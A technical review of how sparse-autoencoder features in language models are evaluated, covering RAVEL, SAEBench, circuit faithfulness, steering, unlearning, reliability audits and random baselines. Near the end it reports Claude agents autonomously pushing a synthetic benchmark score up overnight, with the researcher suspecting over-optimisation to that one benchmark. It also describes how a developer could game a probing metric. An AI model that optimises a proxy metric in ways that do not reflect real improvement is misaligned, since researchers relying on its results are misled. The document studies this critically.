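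Exact ablation is less closely tied to the loss, but training still tends to switch off latents that add to the penalty without lowering KL divergence. Cross-entropy has nearly the same problem. The test is still informative for a local SAE.

It helps to choose a specific behaviour for $m$, such as verb agreement. Agreement makes up a tiny part of the average KL divergence, so an SAE could keep that average low while spoiling agreement. Swaps are a harder test because they produce combinations of latents that no training text produced. An evaluator can also use tasks unlike the training text, such as reasoning about invented words. An end-to-end SAE still has some advantage on all of these tests because it has learned to preserve outputs in general, but a low loss no longer guarantees a good score.

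### Changing one fact and leaving the others

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tests latents by swapping their values between prompts. Its dataset has prompts about five kinds of thing, including cities, verbs and Nobel laureates, each with several attributes. To test whether some latents hold a city's country, the evaluator runs the model on a sentence about Tokyo and records the latents' values at the city's name. The evaluator then runs "Paris is in the country of" and sets the latents at "Paris" to those values. The model should answer "Japan", but with the same swap it should still complete "People in Paris speak" with "French".

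The cause score is the fraction of prompts about the chosen attribute where the answer changes to the other city's value. The isolation score is the fraction of prompts about other attributes where the answer stays the same. The final score is their average:

$$\text{disentanglement} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{cause} + \text{isolation})$$

Under these definitions, an edit that changes nothing scores 0 for cause and 1 for isolation, if the model answered correctly before the edit. Its average is 0.5, so an overall score near that is not a good result, and the two separate scores are more informative than their average.

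Huang and colleagues tested several methods on Llama2-7B. These are the average scores, in per cent, for entities and prompt templates that the methods had not seen:

| Method | Guidance in training | New entities | New templates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SAE | None for the dictionary | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Adversarial probe | Attribute labels | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| DAS | Results of swaps | 56.5 | 57.3 |
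| Multi-task DAS | Results of swaps, including unwanted changes | 60.1 | 65.6 |

DAS (distributed alignment search) looks for a subspace of the activation that produces the right answer when swapped. The multi-task version has the advantage of being trained on both halves of the score, so it serves here as a ceiling. Its result shows that the model's activations can be divided more cleanly than this SAE divided them. The SAE was also modest, with 16,384 latents, and was trained on 100,000 Wikipedia sentences for each kind of entity.

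Some of the shortfall comes from the model itself. No supervised method easily separated country from language or latitude from longitude. If the model stores two attributes together, a faithful dictionary can't separate them.

SAEBench, by Karvonen and colleagues, uses the same scores but picks the latents with a trained mask instead of the linear probe that Huang and colleagues used. They train the mask on 7,000 swaps to choose the latents that score best on cause and isolation together, then test it on 3,000 others. A DAS-based reference reached 0.87. SAEBench also leaves out the SAE's reconstruction error, because adding it back often lowered the score by about 0.02. This is probably because the error at "Paris" still contains information about Paris.

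The mask can select thousands of latents. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, used this procedure to find latents for a city's country in SAEs with about 65,000 latents. The mask selected 2,828 latents from a TopK SAE, 3,654 from a Matryoshka SAE and 12,900 from a ReLU SAE, nearly a fifth of the dictionary. Many of these latents fired on fewer than eight of the prompts, so a single swap changes far fewer latents than the mask selects. Still, an SAE can do well on RAVEL without representing "country" with one latent, or even a few.

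### A task with a known solution

A poor score on RAVEL doesn't show whether a better dictionary exists. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) settled this for one task by building a better dictionary. The task is to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" with "Mary", which GPT-2 small can do. Earlier research had identified the attention heads that do this and the information they pass on: the repeated name, the other name, and the order in which the names appear.

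Makelov and colleagues made one direction for each value of each property by averaging activations. For example,

$$u_{\text{Mary}} = \text{mean}(x \mid \text{other name is Mary}) - \text{mean}(x)$$

They subtracted $u_{\text{Mary}}$ and added $u_{\text{Anna}}$ to make the model treat the other name as Anna. They compared each edit with the best possible one, which replaces the activation with a real one from a prompt about Anna. When the comparison was informative, the model gave the same answer after both edits more than 80% of the time. So a dictionary exists for this task that uses three directions per activation and needs only one of them changed to edit a property.

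They then searched for SAE latents that could do the same job, choosing which to remove and add separately for each prompt, so the search did not assume that a latent had to match one of the three properties. SAEs trained only on prompts of this kind could change the order of the names with up to six latents, and could change the other name to a small extent. SAEs trained on ordinary web text often needed 32 latents or more, and some of those edits replaced almost everything the SAE had reconstructed.

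As a control, the researchers trained SAEs on the task prompts with fixed, random decoder directions. These did much worse than ordinary SAEs trained on the same prompts, so the test can detect useful directions. But the random SAEs did about as well as SAEs trained on web text, the kind people actually use. That is a bad result for the web-text SAEs, although the random SAEs had the advantage of training on the task prompts, and the researchers had tuned none of them carefully. Most of the web-text SAEs recovered only 40% to 90% of the loss against mean ablation.

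Elsewhere the latents looked better. Many could be clearly interpreted in terms of the names and their order, and keeping only the interpretable latents from the task-trained SAEs often preserved much of the model's performance.

The finding most relevant to Goodhart's law concerns one attention head that receives both names. Removing either name changed the model's preference between them by about 0.5, so both matter about equally to the head's work. But over a wide range of settings, the SAEs learned latents for the other name and very few for the repeated one. The directions for the other name were slightly longer, and when the researchers shortened them, the SAEs learned more latents for the repeated name.

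Missing a direction that is 10% longer than another adds 21% more squared reconstruction error, whatever the two directions do for the model. An SAE with room for only one of them will therefore learn the longer one. That choice also gives higher explained variance, so only a test of what the attention head needs would reveal the missing latents.

### Circuits and what the SAE leaves out

Marks and colleagues applied their causal effects to whole circuits. They trained SAEs on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of Pythia-70M, included each SAE's error term as an error node, and measured its effect in the same way as a latent's. To build a circuit for subject-verb agreement, they keep the latents and error terms with large effects and set everything else to its average value. Faithfulness measures how much of the model's preference for the right verb survives:

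$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{nothing})}{m(\text{model}) - m(\text{nothing})}$$

This measure has the same form as loss recovered, but uses a specific behaviour instead of cross-entropy. Fewer than 100 nodes explained most of the behaviour, while a circuit of neurons needed about 1,500 to explain half. Removing just a few latents destroyed the behaviour, even with all the error terms left in place, so these latents clearly matter for agreement.

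The error terms made up 1% to 15% of the variance, but removing those in the residual stream severely disrupted the model and limited how faithful any circuit could be. Removing the errors of the attention and MLP SAEs did less harm. An error node is a whole vector, so a circuit that includes one recovers everything the SAE missed at that point. Marks and colleagues note that this makes comparisons with single neurons unfair.

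They noticed that better SAEs seemed to leave a smaller share of the total effect to the error nodes, and suggested turning this into a measure of SAE quality. One simple version would be

$$\text{error share} = \frac{\sum |\text{effect of errors}|}{\sum |\text{effect of errors}| + \sum |\text{effect of latents}|}$$

For a local SAE and a named behaviour, this would be a reasonably independent metric, but it can improve without the SAE explaining anything more. Suppose the errors have a total absolute effect of 1 and the latents a total of 3, for an error share of 25%. Adding two latents with effects of 5 and $-5$, which cancel out, cuts the share to 7%. The metric would also be less independent for an SAE trained on KL divergence, because a small error share would be a result of the training.

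For their comparison with neurons, Marks and colleagues used the values that an MLP adds to the residual stream. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, later repeated the agreement tests on Llama 3.1 8B using the activations inside the MLP, just before its last matrix. This made the neuron circuits about 100 times smaller. With a better attribution method as well, about 200 neurons reproduced the behaviour almost perfectly, matching SAEs on the MLP outputs.

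Neurons also leave no error term, because they are the model's own parts. A small, faithful circuit is not by itself evidence that an SAE has found the right units, since the neurons that SAEs were meant to improve on can form one too. But agreement is a narrow task. A neuron that responds to many unrelated things in ordinary text may respond to only one of them in a few hundred sentences built from four templates, so broader tasks might better separate SAE features from neurons.

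The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, published in 2025, tests both kinds of claim. One track scores methods for finding circuits, and Arora and colleagues report that their attribution method did best there. The other scores methods for finding the part of an activation that holds a particular intermediate value in a task, and checks their answers with swaps much like RAVEL's. DAS was the strongest method on that track, and SAE latents did no better than neurons.

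### Steering and unlearning

Changing a latent can change the model's output even if the latent doesn't match anything the model normally uses. Suppose a later layer ignores a coordinate unless its value exceeds 10, and the value never exceeds 3 in ordinary text. Ablating a latent for that coordinate has no effect on the output, but setting the latent to 50 changes the output a lot because it pushes the coordinate past 10. Experiments that push a latent far beyond its usual range therefore test whether the latent can steer the model, which may be all a user wants, but they are weak evidence about how the model processes ordinary text.

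SAEBench's unlearning test measures how well an SAE can be used to remove dangerous knowledge of biology from Gemma-2-2B while keeping the rest of the model's knowledge. The evaluator discards latents that fire too often on Wikipedia text, then takes the 10 or 20 that fire most often on biology papers. Whenever one of them fires, the evaluator sets it to a negative value between $-25$ and $-200$. The score depends on how far accuracy falls on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, provided that accuracy on unrelated subjects, such as geography and American history, stays above 99%.

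Suppose a latent usually has an activity of 5 on biology text. Ablating it, which sets it to zero, moves the model's activation by 5 units, while setting it to $-100$ moves the activation by 105. A change that large could spoil the model's answers even in a direction unrelated to biology. The latents could therefore pass the test just by recognising biology text, as long as the change is large enough to do damage there. Moving the activation in a random direction whenever the same latents fire would show how much the direction itself contributes.

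The test also has practical weaknesses. The evaluator tries 16 combinations of settings and reports the best, which favours lucky results. Gemma-2-2B did well enough on only one of the available question sets to have much to unlearn. SAEs on late layers scored close to zero whatever their size. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* left unlearning out of its audit because the test needs chat models, so there is less evidence about its reliability than about that of the other metrics.

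Karvonen and colleagues chose ablation over steering for SCR and TPP because strongly steering a few latents can change the model's behaviour even if dozens of others represent the same concept.

Steering is still worth testing for its own sake, because it is one of the main things people hoped to do with SAEs. AxBench, a 2025 benchmark, compared SAE latents with prompting and several simple methods. Prompting steered best, and Hoang and colleagues describe SAE latents as unreliable for steering and often worse than simpler baselines. This shows that SAEs are currently poor steering tools. It is weaker evidence that their latents are wrong, since changing a correct feature's activation may not steer the model well.

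The choice of latents may be part of the problem. Hoang and colleagues cite Arad and others, who distinguish latents that mainly track patterns in the input from latents with an understandable effect on the output. Someone who picks a latent because it fires on text about San Francisco may get one that does little to make the model produce text about the city.

### How effects vary from text to text

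Gao and colleagues measured the pattern of a latent's effects without choosing a task. They reasoned that if a model's computation is sparse, a natural feature should affect only a few of the possible next tokens. They ablated one latent at a time in GPT-2 small and recorded how the score of every token in the vocabulary changed, at that position and later ones, 16 in all. At each position they subtracted the median change, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities as they were. If the resulting list of $N$ changes is $\Delta$, the metric is

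$$\frac{1}{N}\left(\frac{\lVert\Delta\rVert_1}{\lVert\Delta\rVert_2}\right)^2$$

If 100 of the changes are equal and the rest are zero, the squared ratio is 100, so it acts as a count of the tokens affected. SAE latents scored 10% to 14%, compared with 60% for single coordinates of the residual stream and about 64% for random vectors. With GPT-2's vocabulary of roughly 50,000, the SAE scores are still equivalent to 5,000 to 7,000 tokens at each position. Effects were generally sparser for SAEs with larger dictionaries or more active latents ($k$), although the trend with $k$ reversed when it reached 512.

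Ablation sparsity shares no term with any of the training losses and needs no labels. But it measures only how concentrated a latent's effects are, not how large. A latent that changes one token's score by 0.001 and has no other effect gets the best possible result. Ablation sparsity therefore has to be combined with a measure of effect size to assess a latent's importance.

Hoang and colleagues tested both in 2026, with SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. To test importance, they used four tasks where the answer depends on the prompt. In one, the model sees a sequence of random words, then part of it again, and has to supply the next word. In another, the model is given rules about invented words, such as "Every storpist is a stopin". For each task, they picked the latents that were active on at least 90% of the examples, ablated them together, and measured accuracy on questions the model had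 answered correctly before. They repeated this with 20 random sets of other latents that fired about as often and as strongly.

| Task | TopK: chosen latents ablated | TopK: random sets | ReLU: chosen latents ablated | ReLU: random sets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copying a sequence | 65.1% | 95.7% | 95.7% | 98.3% |
| Matching words to labels | 18.4% | 93.6% | 76.5% | 93.4% |
| Rules with invented words | 47.1% | 95.7% | 71.3% | 94.4% |
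| Translating a word | 72.9% | 98.2% | 89.9% | 98.7% |

Ablation is a better test than steering of whether the model uses the latents. The researchers reduce the latents from their natural activity to zero and add the SAE's reconstruction error back, so a poor reconstruction can't explain the drop. The random sets rule out the possibility that removing any equally active latents would have the same effect. Removing only nine TopK latents caused the fall to 18.4%.

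The smaller drops for the ReLU SAE are harder to interpret. Its chosen sets were at least as large, with 78 latents for the invented words, but the rest of the information may be in latents that fire on fewer than 90% of the examples. The method can show that a group of latents matters, but not that every latent in the group matters or that no latents outside it do.

Hoang and colleagues then ablated the latents one at a time, in up to 64 texts each, and asked whether the output moved in the same direction every time. For a latent with effects $\Delta_1, \dots, \Delta_n$, they average the cosine similarity over all pairs:

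$$C = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{a \neq b} \frac{\Delta_a \cdot \Delta_b}{\lVert\Delta_a\rVert\,\lVert\Delta_b\rVert}$$

A latent that always pushes the output the same way has $C = 1$. Only 3 of the 239 latents selected for the four tasks counted as having a single consistent direction. Latents for a city's country more often had effects that stayed within a few directions, but only 25 of the 10,632 with enough data counted as having a single one. Most latents fitted none of the patterns the researchers had defined, and the researchers chose the cut-offs themselves, so the finding that consistent latents are rare is more reliable than the exact counts.

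This is expected for copying, because a latent that helps the model copy makes "apple" more likely in one prompt and "car" more likely in the next. An evaluator who tracked its effect on "apple" over many prompts would find almost no effect and might discard a latent the model relies on. Measuring the effect on each prompt's correct answer, as the accuracy test does, avoids this problem.

The same difference between information and use has come up outside language. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) studies a physics model that estimates the direction of neutrinos, and sorts latents into candidates, validated read-outs and causal features. Replacing the model's activations with the main SAE's reconstructions changed the estimated direction by 0.65° on average, compared with 56° when the average activation was used instead. So when changing a latent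 has no effect, poor reconstruction does not explain it. The study also trains dictionaries to preserve the model's output, as a stress test of whether they recover mechanisms that a physicist could name. It draws a conclusion about the model only if that conclusion holds across random seeds and SAE designs.

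## How reliable the replacement metrics are

An independent metric's scores can still vary from run to run, or stay consistent but measure something other than feature quality. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, David Chanin, who also worked on SAEBench, checked six of its metrics for both problems: sparse probing on five datasets; sae-probes, a newer version that uses 113 datasets; SCR; TPP; automated interpretability; and RAVEL. The audit left out absorption, which measures one specific fault.

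### Repeated runs on one SAE

Chanin ran each metric five times, with different random seeds, on the same Gemma Scope SAE with about 65,000 latents, so any spread in the scores came from the metric. The standard deviation was 0.2% of the average score for sae-probes and for RAVEL's overall score, 0.5% for automated interpretability, and 1.2% for sparse probing with one latent. It was 4.4% for SCR with 10 latents ablated and 23% for TPP with 50.

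These percentages depend on where each scale starts. Automated interpretability starts at about 0.71, so only 0.125 of the SAE's 0.839 reflects useful descriptions. The standard deviation of 0.004 is about 3% of that 0.125, not much better than SCR's percentage. TPP's percentage makes it look less reliable than it is, because its scale starts at zero and this SAE averaged only 0.094.

A more useful figure is the smallest difference between two SAEs that one run of each can establish. If a metric's standard deviation is $s$, the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of $s\sqrt{2}$. Chanin estimated $s$ from only five runs, so a 95% test needs a wider margin than usual:

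$$|\Delta|^* = t_{0.025,\,4}\; s\sqrt{2} \approx 2.78 \times 1.41\, s \approx 3.93\, s$$

This is 0.008 for sae-probes with five latents, 0.035 for sparse probing with one latent, and 0.083 for TPP with 50 latents. TPP could therefore distinguish two SAEs only if their scores differed by nearly as much as a typical TPP score.

### Scores during training

Chanin also followed four SAEs, two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka, through 1.5 billion tokens of training on Gemma-2-2B, with an L0 of 50 or 100. Their sparse probing, automated interpretability and overall RAVEL scores rose during training. TPP rose for all four SAEs when the evaluator ablated 10 latents, but fell for all four when it ablated 50 or more latents. SCR fell for both BatchTopK SAEs even with 10 latents, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens.

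Chanin counts a falling score as a clear fault in the metric. This assumes that training improves an SAE's features, which people dispute. Absorption lowers the training loss, and an SAE with too low an L0 can reduce its reconstruction error by mixing features. A metric that fell while this was happening would be working correctly. A falling score during training is therefore weak evidence against SCR and TPP unless something else shows that the SAEs were improving.

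### Correlation with known features

Synthetic data can supply that evidence. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) builds 768-dimensional activations from 16,384 known features. Many of the features form trees, so a feature like "golden retriever" can be present only when "dog" is. Some features tend to occur together, and a few are much more common than the rest. The SAEs get only 4,096 latents because a real language model probably has more features than any SAE has latents.

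For the audit, Chanin trained 35 SAEs on this data, using five designs at seven sparsity levels, and adapted sparse probing, SCR and TPP to the same data. For example, a probing task might be to detect whether feature 1,347 is present. Chanin measured the true quality of each dictionary by pairing its directions one-to-one with true features to maximize total similarity, then averaging the similarity of the pairs. The last column of the table gives the rank correlation between each metric and this average.

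| Metric | Latents used | Variation across runs | During training | Correlation with truth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sparse probing | 1 | 1.2% | Rises | +0.48 to +0.70 |
| TPP | 10 | 39% | Rises | −0.03 |
| TPP | 500 | 2.8% | Falls | +0.60 |
| SCR | 10 | 4.4% | Falls for BatchTopK | +0.65 |
| SCR | 500 | 6.2% | Falls | −0.64 |

Sparse probing did best, with a correlation that reached +0.87 when it used 16 latents and labels that combined several features. On features that were probably too rare for the SAEs to have learned, the correlation was weak or negative, as it should be. But sparse probing is poor at distinguishing good SAEs from very good ones. With 16 latents, nearly every SAE detected single features with over 99% accuracy, even though the SAEs' average similarity to the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

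TPP scores with 10 latents did not correlate with the ground truth. With 500 latents they correlated fairly well, but the correlation was even higher, at +0.71, for the rare features that the SAEs had probably not learned. The score must therefore reflect something other than good latents for the concepts it tests.

SCR with 10 latents correlated fairly well with true SAE quality, but a perfect dictionary scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. With 500 latents, better SAEs tended to score worse, probably because a perfect dictionary keeps the unwanted concept in one latent. Ablating that latent removes the concept, and the other 499 ablations can only remove information that the classifier needs. An SAE that spreads the concept over 300 latents has fewer unnecessary ablations. The same effect could explain why TPP rose during training with 10 latents but fell with 50.

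Chanin also found that SCR's correlation with the truth was +0.90 on one variant of the synthetic data and −0.10 on another. But each figure comes from only five trained SAEs. The rank correlation between two unrelated lists of five has a standard deviation of 0.5, so much of the difference could be chance.

The audit recommends avoiding SCR and TPP, and the synthetic results justify this better than the training curves do. The synthetic test did not cover RAVEL or automated interpretability, because synthetic features have no names and no network uses them.

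### Precision and validity

None of the replacement metrics separated SAEs as cleanly as reconstruction error. For the four SAEs trained on 1.5 billion tokens, Chanin divided the spread between the SAEs' average scores by the jitter between checkpoints of the same SAE. The ratio was 14.2 for reconstruction error, 5.4 to 6.6 for sae-probes, 2.6 for RAVEL's overall score and 1.8 for automated interpretability.

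A second set of SAEs was harder to tell apart. Chanin trained four versions of the Matryoshka design three times each. The versions differed only in how many nested groups each training step used. Only seven of 34 scores reliably distinguished them. Four were basic measures such as reconstruction error, and the other three were sae-probes with one latent, sae-probes with five latents, and RAVEL's overall score. Reconstruction error put the four versions in the same order all three times, with the fewest groups first.

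We can learn little about features from that consistency. Reconstruction error measures precisely how much accuracy the SAE loses with the extra groups, but the groups are meant to improve the latents.

On synthetic data, an SAE can reconstruct its inputs accurately without learning the correct features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that Matryoshka SAEs matched the known features best, despite poor explained variance. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time and subtract each one's contribution before choosing the next, had the highest explained variance but learned poor features. When the researchers put the same features into fewer dimensions, so that the features overlapped more, explained variance fell for the other designs but rose for Matching Pursuit, even as its features got worse. Matching Pursuit was using accidental overlaps between features to improve its reconstructions.

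Whether a noisy metric is better than a precise one depends on how noisy it is. Suppose a metric would have a correlation $v$ with true quality if it had no random error, and that a share $R$ of the variation in its scores is real. If the error is independent of everything else, the correlation one actually gets is

$$r = v\sqrt{R}$$

In an invented example, one metric has no noise but is only weakly linked to quality, with $v = 0.3$, so $r = 0.3$. A second has $v = 0.7$, but half of its variance is noise, so $r = 0.7 \times \sqrt{0.5}$, or about 0.49. Averaging four runs of the second metric raises its $R$ from 0.5 to 0.8 and its $r$ to about 0.63, but averaging can't improve the first because it has no noise to remove.

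sae-probes does not detect errors in an SAE's decoder, although its precision and its close relation to the metric that did best on synthetic data make it look like the best choice. Chanin shuffled the decoder directions of another Gemma Scope SAE, so that a latent firing on French text might write the direction that belonged to a latent for baseball. The sae-probes score stayed at 0.881. Sparse probing and automated interpretability scores did not change either, because all three metrics depend only on when latents fire. RAVEL fell from 0.697 to 0.290, and SCR and TPP fell to about zero.

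Someone who wants to use a latent's direction to steer the model or study what it represents therefore learns nothing about that direction from sae-probes. Of the metrics that do depend on the directions, the audit still recommends only RAVEL.

### Baselines with random parts

Anton Korznikov and colleagues approached the problem from the other side, in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They built SAEs that should be bad and checked whether the metrics noticed. Each had a part that started out random and could not learn freely:

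- In the first version, the decoder directions stayed at their random starting values while the encoder trained.
- In the second, the encoder's weights stayed random while the decoder and the firing thresholds trained.
- In the third, the directions could move, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value.

The headline result is that these baselines nearly matched fully trained SAEs. They scored 0.87 against 0.90 on automated interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing, which is RAVEL's overall score. But no single baseline did all of this. These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160, at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B:

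| Version | Explained variance | Probing, 1 latent | Probing, 5 latents | Causal editing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fully trained | 85% | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Directions near random | 79% | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Directions random | 57% | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Encoder random | 48% | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The version with random directions scores best on probing and worst on editing. The version with directions near random has the best editing score but one of the lower probing scores.

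At this layer, each metric fell when the part it depends on was random. Shuffling the decoder showed that probing depends only on the encoder, which trained normally in the version with random directions, so that version's good probing score is expected. A random encoder is a fairer test of probing, and it lowered the score from 0.721 to 0.638. It also reduced interpretability, with only about 30% of its latents scoring above 0.7. Random directions are a fair test of causal editing, and they lowered that score from 0.720 to 0.554, when an edit that changes nothing would get about 0.5.

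The version with directions near random is a harder case, because it matched the trained SAE on editing. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a random direction has almost no chance of starting within a similarity of 0.8 of any given feature, and infer that this baseline can't have learned the model's features. The calculation is right, but a latent can be useful with a much lower similarity. Let $r$ be the random starting direction and $u$ any perpendicular direction of length one. The constraint allows

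$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,u$$

In a space of 2,304 dimensions, nearly every feature is almost perpendicular to $r$, so training can point $u$ at almost any feature. The latent then has a similarity of 0.6 to that feature, compared with about 0.02 typically for two random directions, so the baseline can learn a great deal. Tightening the constraint to 0.95 still let a latent reach a similarity of 0.31, and the editing score fell only to 0.681.

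The comparison is less informative at layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B. Every version there, including the fully trained SAEs, scored between 0.48 and 0.54 on causal editing. The scores are similar because none of the versions could edit much.

Across all three layers, the trained SAEs were significantly better than the baselines in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing with one latent and 20 of 30 on editing, so it is too strong to say that the baselines as a group match them. But the gaps are small, which makes an absolute score weak evidence that an SAE is good. If an SAE with random directions gets 0.69 on sparse probing, a new design that gets 0.70 has barely improved on it.

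Korznikov and colleagues report that the best baselines were only 3% to 8% behind SAEs even with five latents. This is their reply to the possible objection that a concept might belong to a group of latents, so that testing one at a time misses what the SAE learned. They add that people label and steer latents individually, so a dictionary whose latents only worked in groups would not support that use.

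### SAEs trained on random networks

One can also randomise the language model instead of the SAE. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. A random model has learned nothing from text, so its SAE has no learned features to find.

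The researchers scored 100 latents from each SAE. A language model wrote a description of each latent, and a judge then decided whether the tokens marked in a text matched the description. In many settings, latents from the random models scored about as well as latents from the trained ones. The gap was visible in small models and narrowed in large ones. As a control, the researchers replaced each token's embedding with fresh noise every time the token appeared, and scores fell nearly to chance.

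The control shows why the random models do so well. A random network still turns the same word into a similar activation each time, so an SAE can learn a latent that fires on that word and little else. The description "fires on the word 'Tuesday'" is easy to write and easy to check. To detect this, Heap and colleagues measured how widely a latent's activity spreads over different tokens. If $a_t$ is the share of the activity that falls on token $t$, the entropy is

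$$H = -\sum_t a_t \log_2 a_t$$

A latent that fires on one token has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on eight tokens has an entropy of 3. Entropy rose in later layers of the trained models, as one would expect if latents become more abstract, but tended to stay low in the random models. Entropy alone can't serve as a quality score, though, because the noise control had high entropy throughout.

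A participant in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* relayed a reply from Karvonen, Marks and other researchers that the results are valid but partly due to the scoring method. That may be so, but SAEBench, which scores latents differently, also found only a small gap between Pythia-1B and a random copy. Another reply is that the SAE worked correctly, because a random network does carry information about individual words. Heap and colleagues allow that an SAE could be describing that information faithfully. They claim only that a high average score can't show that SAEs on trained models find anything more.

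This result is clearer evidence against the metric than the frozen baseline results are. The two language models certainly differ in what they have learned, so a score that measured learned features should differ between them. In contrast, a small gap between a frozen baseline and a fully trained SAE could mean either that the metric is insensitive or that the fully trained SAE is poor.

When a trained SAE scores only slightly higher than random directions, the metric may be insensitive or the SAE may be poor. A dictionary known to be good can help decide which. On RAVEL at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, random directions score 0.55 and the trained SAE 0.72, while a supervised method reached 0.87 in the SAEBench tests. A better method can therefore score higher on this metric, so part of the small gap between the SAE and random directions is due to the SAE. Automated interpretability has no such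 reference, since nobody has a dictionary of a language model's true features.

### Earlier comparisons without SCR and TPP

Matryoshka SAEs led on five metrics in tests by Karvonen and colleagues, including SCR and TPP. Without those two metrics, they still lead on absorption and RAVEL and are at or near the top on sparse probing. The RAVEL result is the strongest remaining evidence for them, because their nested groups directly discourage absorption, so a good absorption score is expected.

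Results on synthetic data give some support to Matryoshka's advantage. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that Matryoshka latents were the best detectors of the true features, with an average F1 of about 0.88, and the design kept its lead when they varied the correlations, frequencies and depth of the trees. But when Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on the same synthetic data, Matryoshka recovered the features worst of four designs. At an L0 of 20, its average similarity to the true features was 0.309, compared with 0.644 for TopK. The two teams measured recovery differently, and many Matryoshka latents never fire at low L0 unless the training includes a correction. Matryoshka's advantage is probably real, but it seems to depend on how well the SAE is trained.

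The case against end-to-end SAEs also can't rely on two of its metrics. The remaining evidence from Karvonen's 2025 comparison is their lower scores on RAVEL and absorption. The RAVEL result is unlikely to be measurement noise, because one evaluation run can detect a difference of 0.004. It could still be training noise, since retraining Chanin's four Matryoshka versions with a new seed changed RAVEL about as much as switching between versions did. Nobody has audited these metrics on end-to-end SAEs, so we also don't know whether they measure those SAEs fairly. The evidence that end-to-end dictionaries are unstable across seeds is unaffected, because it doesn't depend on any SAEBench score.

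The TPP gain Chen and colleagues found after adapting Gemma-2-2B to a frozen SAE now looks doubtful too. The gain was 0.040. By the audit's estimates, the smallest difference a single run can establish is 0.039 with 500 latents ablated and 0.086 with 100, so the gain is at best borderline. It appeared at every number of latents tested, but those tests probably shared texts and probes, so they don't confirm it independently.

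### When the replacements become targets

If researchers choose SAEs by these metrics, Goodhart's law will apply to the metrics too. Noise alone can cause the regressional kind. Suppose a team trains 20 SAEs of equal quality and publishes the one with the highest TPP score at 50 latents. If the errors are normally distributed, the highest score will be about 1.87 standard deviations above the average. With the audit's standard deviation of 0.021, that inflates the published SAE's score by 0.039, or about 40% of a typical score. The same selection on sae-probes with five latents inflates the score by only 0.004. Scoring the chosen SAE again with a new seed would remove most of this error.

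Designing an SAE around a metric is harder to correct for, because repeated runs would keep producing a high score. For example, a developer could take an SAE with 65,536 latents and train 113 of them on the labels of the 113 sae-probes tasks, one per task. The SAE would score extremely well on the metric even if the other 99.8% of its latents were meaningless.

AI agents can do this kind of optimisation with little human effort. In *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs*, a researcher told Anthropic's model Claude to improve SAEs on SynthSAEBench and left it running overnight. The F1 score rose from 0.88 to 0.95. Within another day, with some human input, it reached 0.97, about the level of classifiers trained directly on the labels. Part of the gain came from an algorithm in a 2010 paper that the researcher had never heard of. The researcher said in the comments that they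 suspected many of the high scores came from over-optimising for this one synthetic model.

Bart Bussmann replied that a separate group of Claude agents had reached 0.989 on the same task with a different method, which checks whether removing each active latent would make the reconstruction worse.

F1 on SynthSAEBench avoids the flaw in cross-entropy because it compares latents with the true features, so an SAE that scores 0.97 has learned to detect when those features are present. But the synthetic data is itself a proxy for a language model. An encoder could exploit the fact that every feature is a single fixed direction, or that the trees all have the same shape, and the gain would disappear on real activations. Training the new designs on a language model and scoring them with metrics that the agents never saw would show whether this has happened.

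### Better evaluation practice

Korznikov and colleagues propose training their three baselines on the same data as any new SAE design, scoring all four SAEs on the same metrics, repeating this with several seeds, and reporting the gap for each metric separately. Heap and colleagues want routine comparisons with random language models. Both proposals replace an absolute score with the difference from a baseline known to be poor.

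It is tempting to go further and rescale the result, as loss recovered does:

$$\text{rescaled score} = \frac{\text{SAE} - \text{baseline}}{\text{reference} - \text{baseline}}$$

On the RAVEL figures above, the trained SAE scores $(0.720-0.554)/(0.87-0.554)$, or about 53%, when the baseline is random directions, but −6% when the baseline is directions near random. The choice of baseline therefore matters as much as it did for loss recovered, and researchers should also report the raw scores.

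Random baselines are also useful for measuring agreement between seeds. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* compares each agreement score with the score for random dictionaries. It also treats pairs of runs as dependent, because each run appears in several pairs. With five training runs, one unusual run can distort four of the ten pairwise scores.

Metrics can also be improved. Chanin attributes the reliability of sae-probes to more careful probe fitting and to its 113 datasets, compared with 5 for ordinary sparse probing and 2 each for SCR and TPP. Similar changes could improve RAVEL. Its SAEBench version works only with Gemma-2-2B, because the names and prompts were written for that model, so a design could score better on RAVEL without improving at anything else.

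None of this protects a metric that everyone optimises, so researchers also need to keep some tests out of development. A team could tune its SAEs on sae-probes and SynthSAEBench, choose a final version, and only then run RAVEL and a practical task such as detecting harmful requests. If the team used results from the reserved tests to choose between designs, those tests would no longer be independent.

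Practical tasks also become less informative as designers tune SAEs to them, so their datasets need replacing from time to time, ideally by people who don't design SAEs. Scores on a new dataset can't be compared with older scores unless someone runs the old SAEs on the new data, which is only possible if their designers have released the weights.

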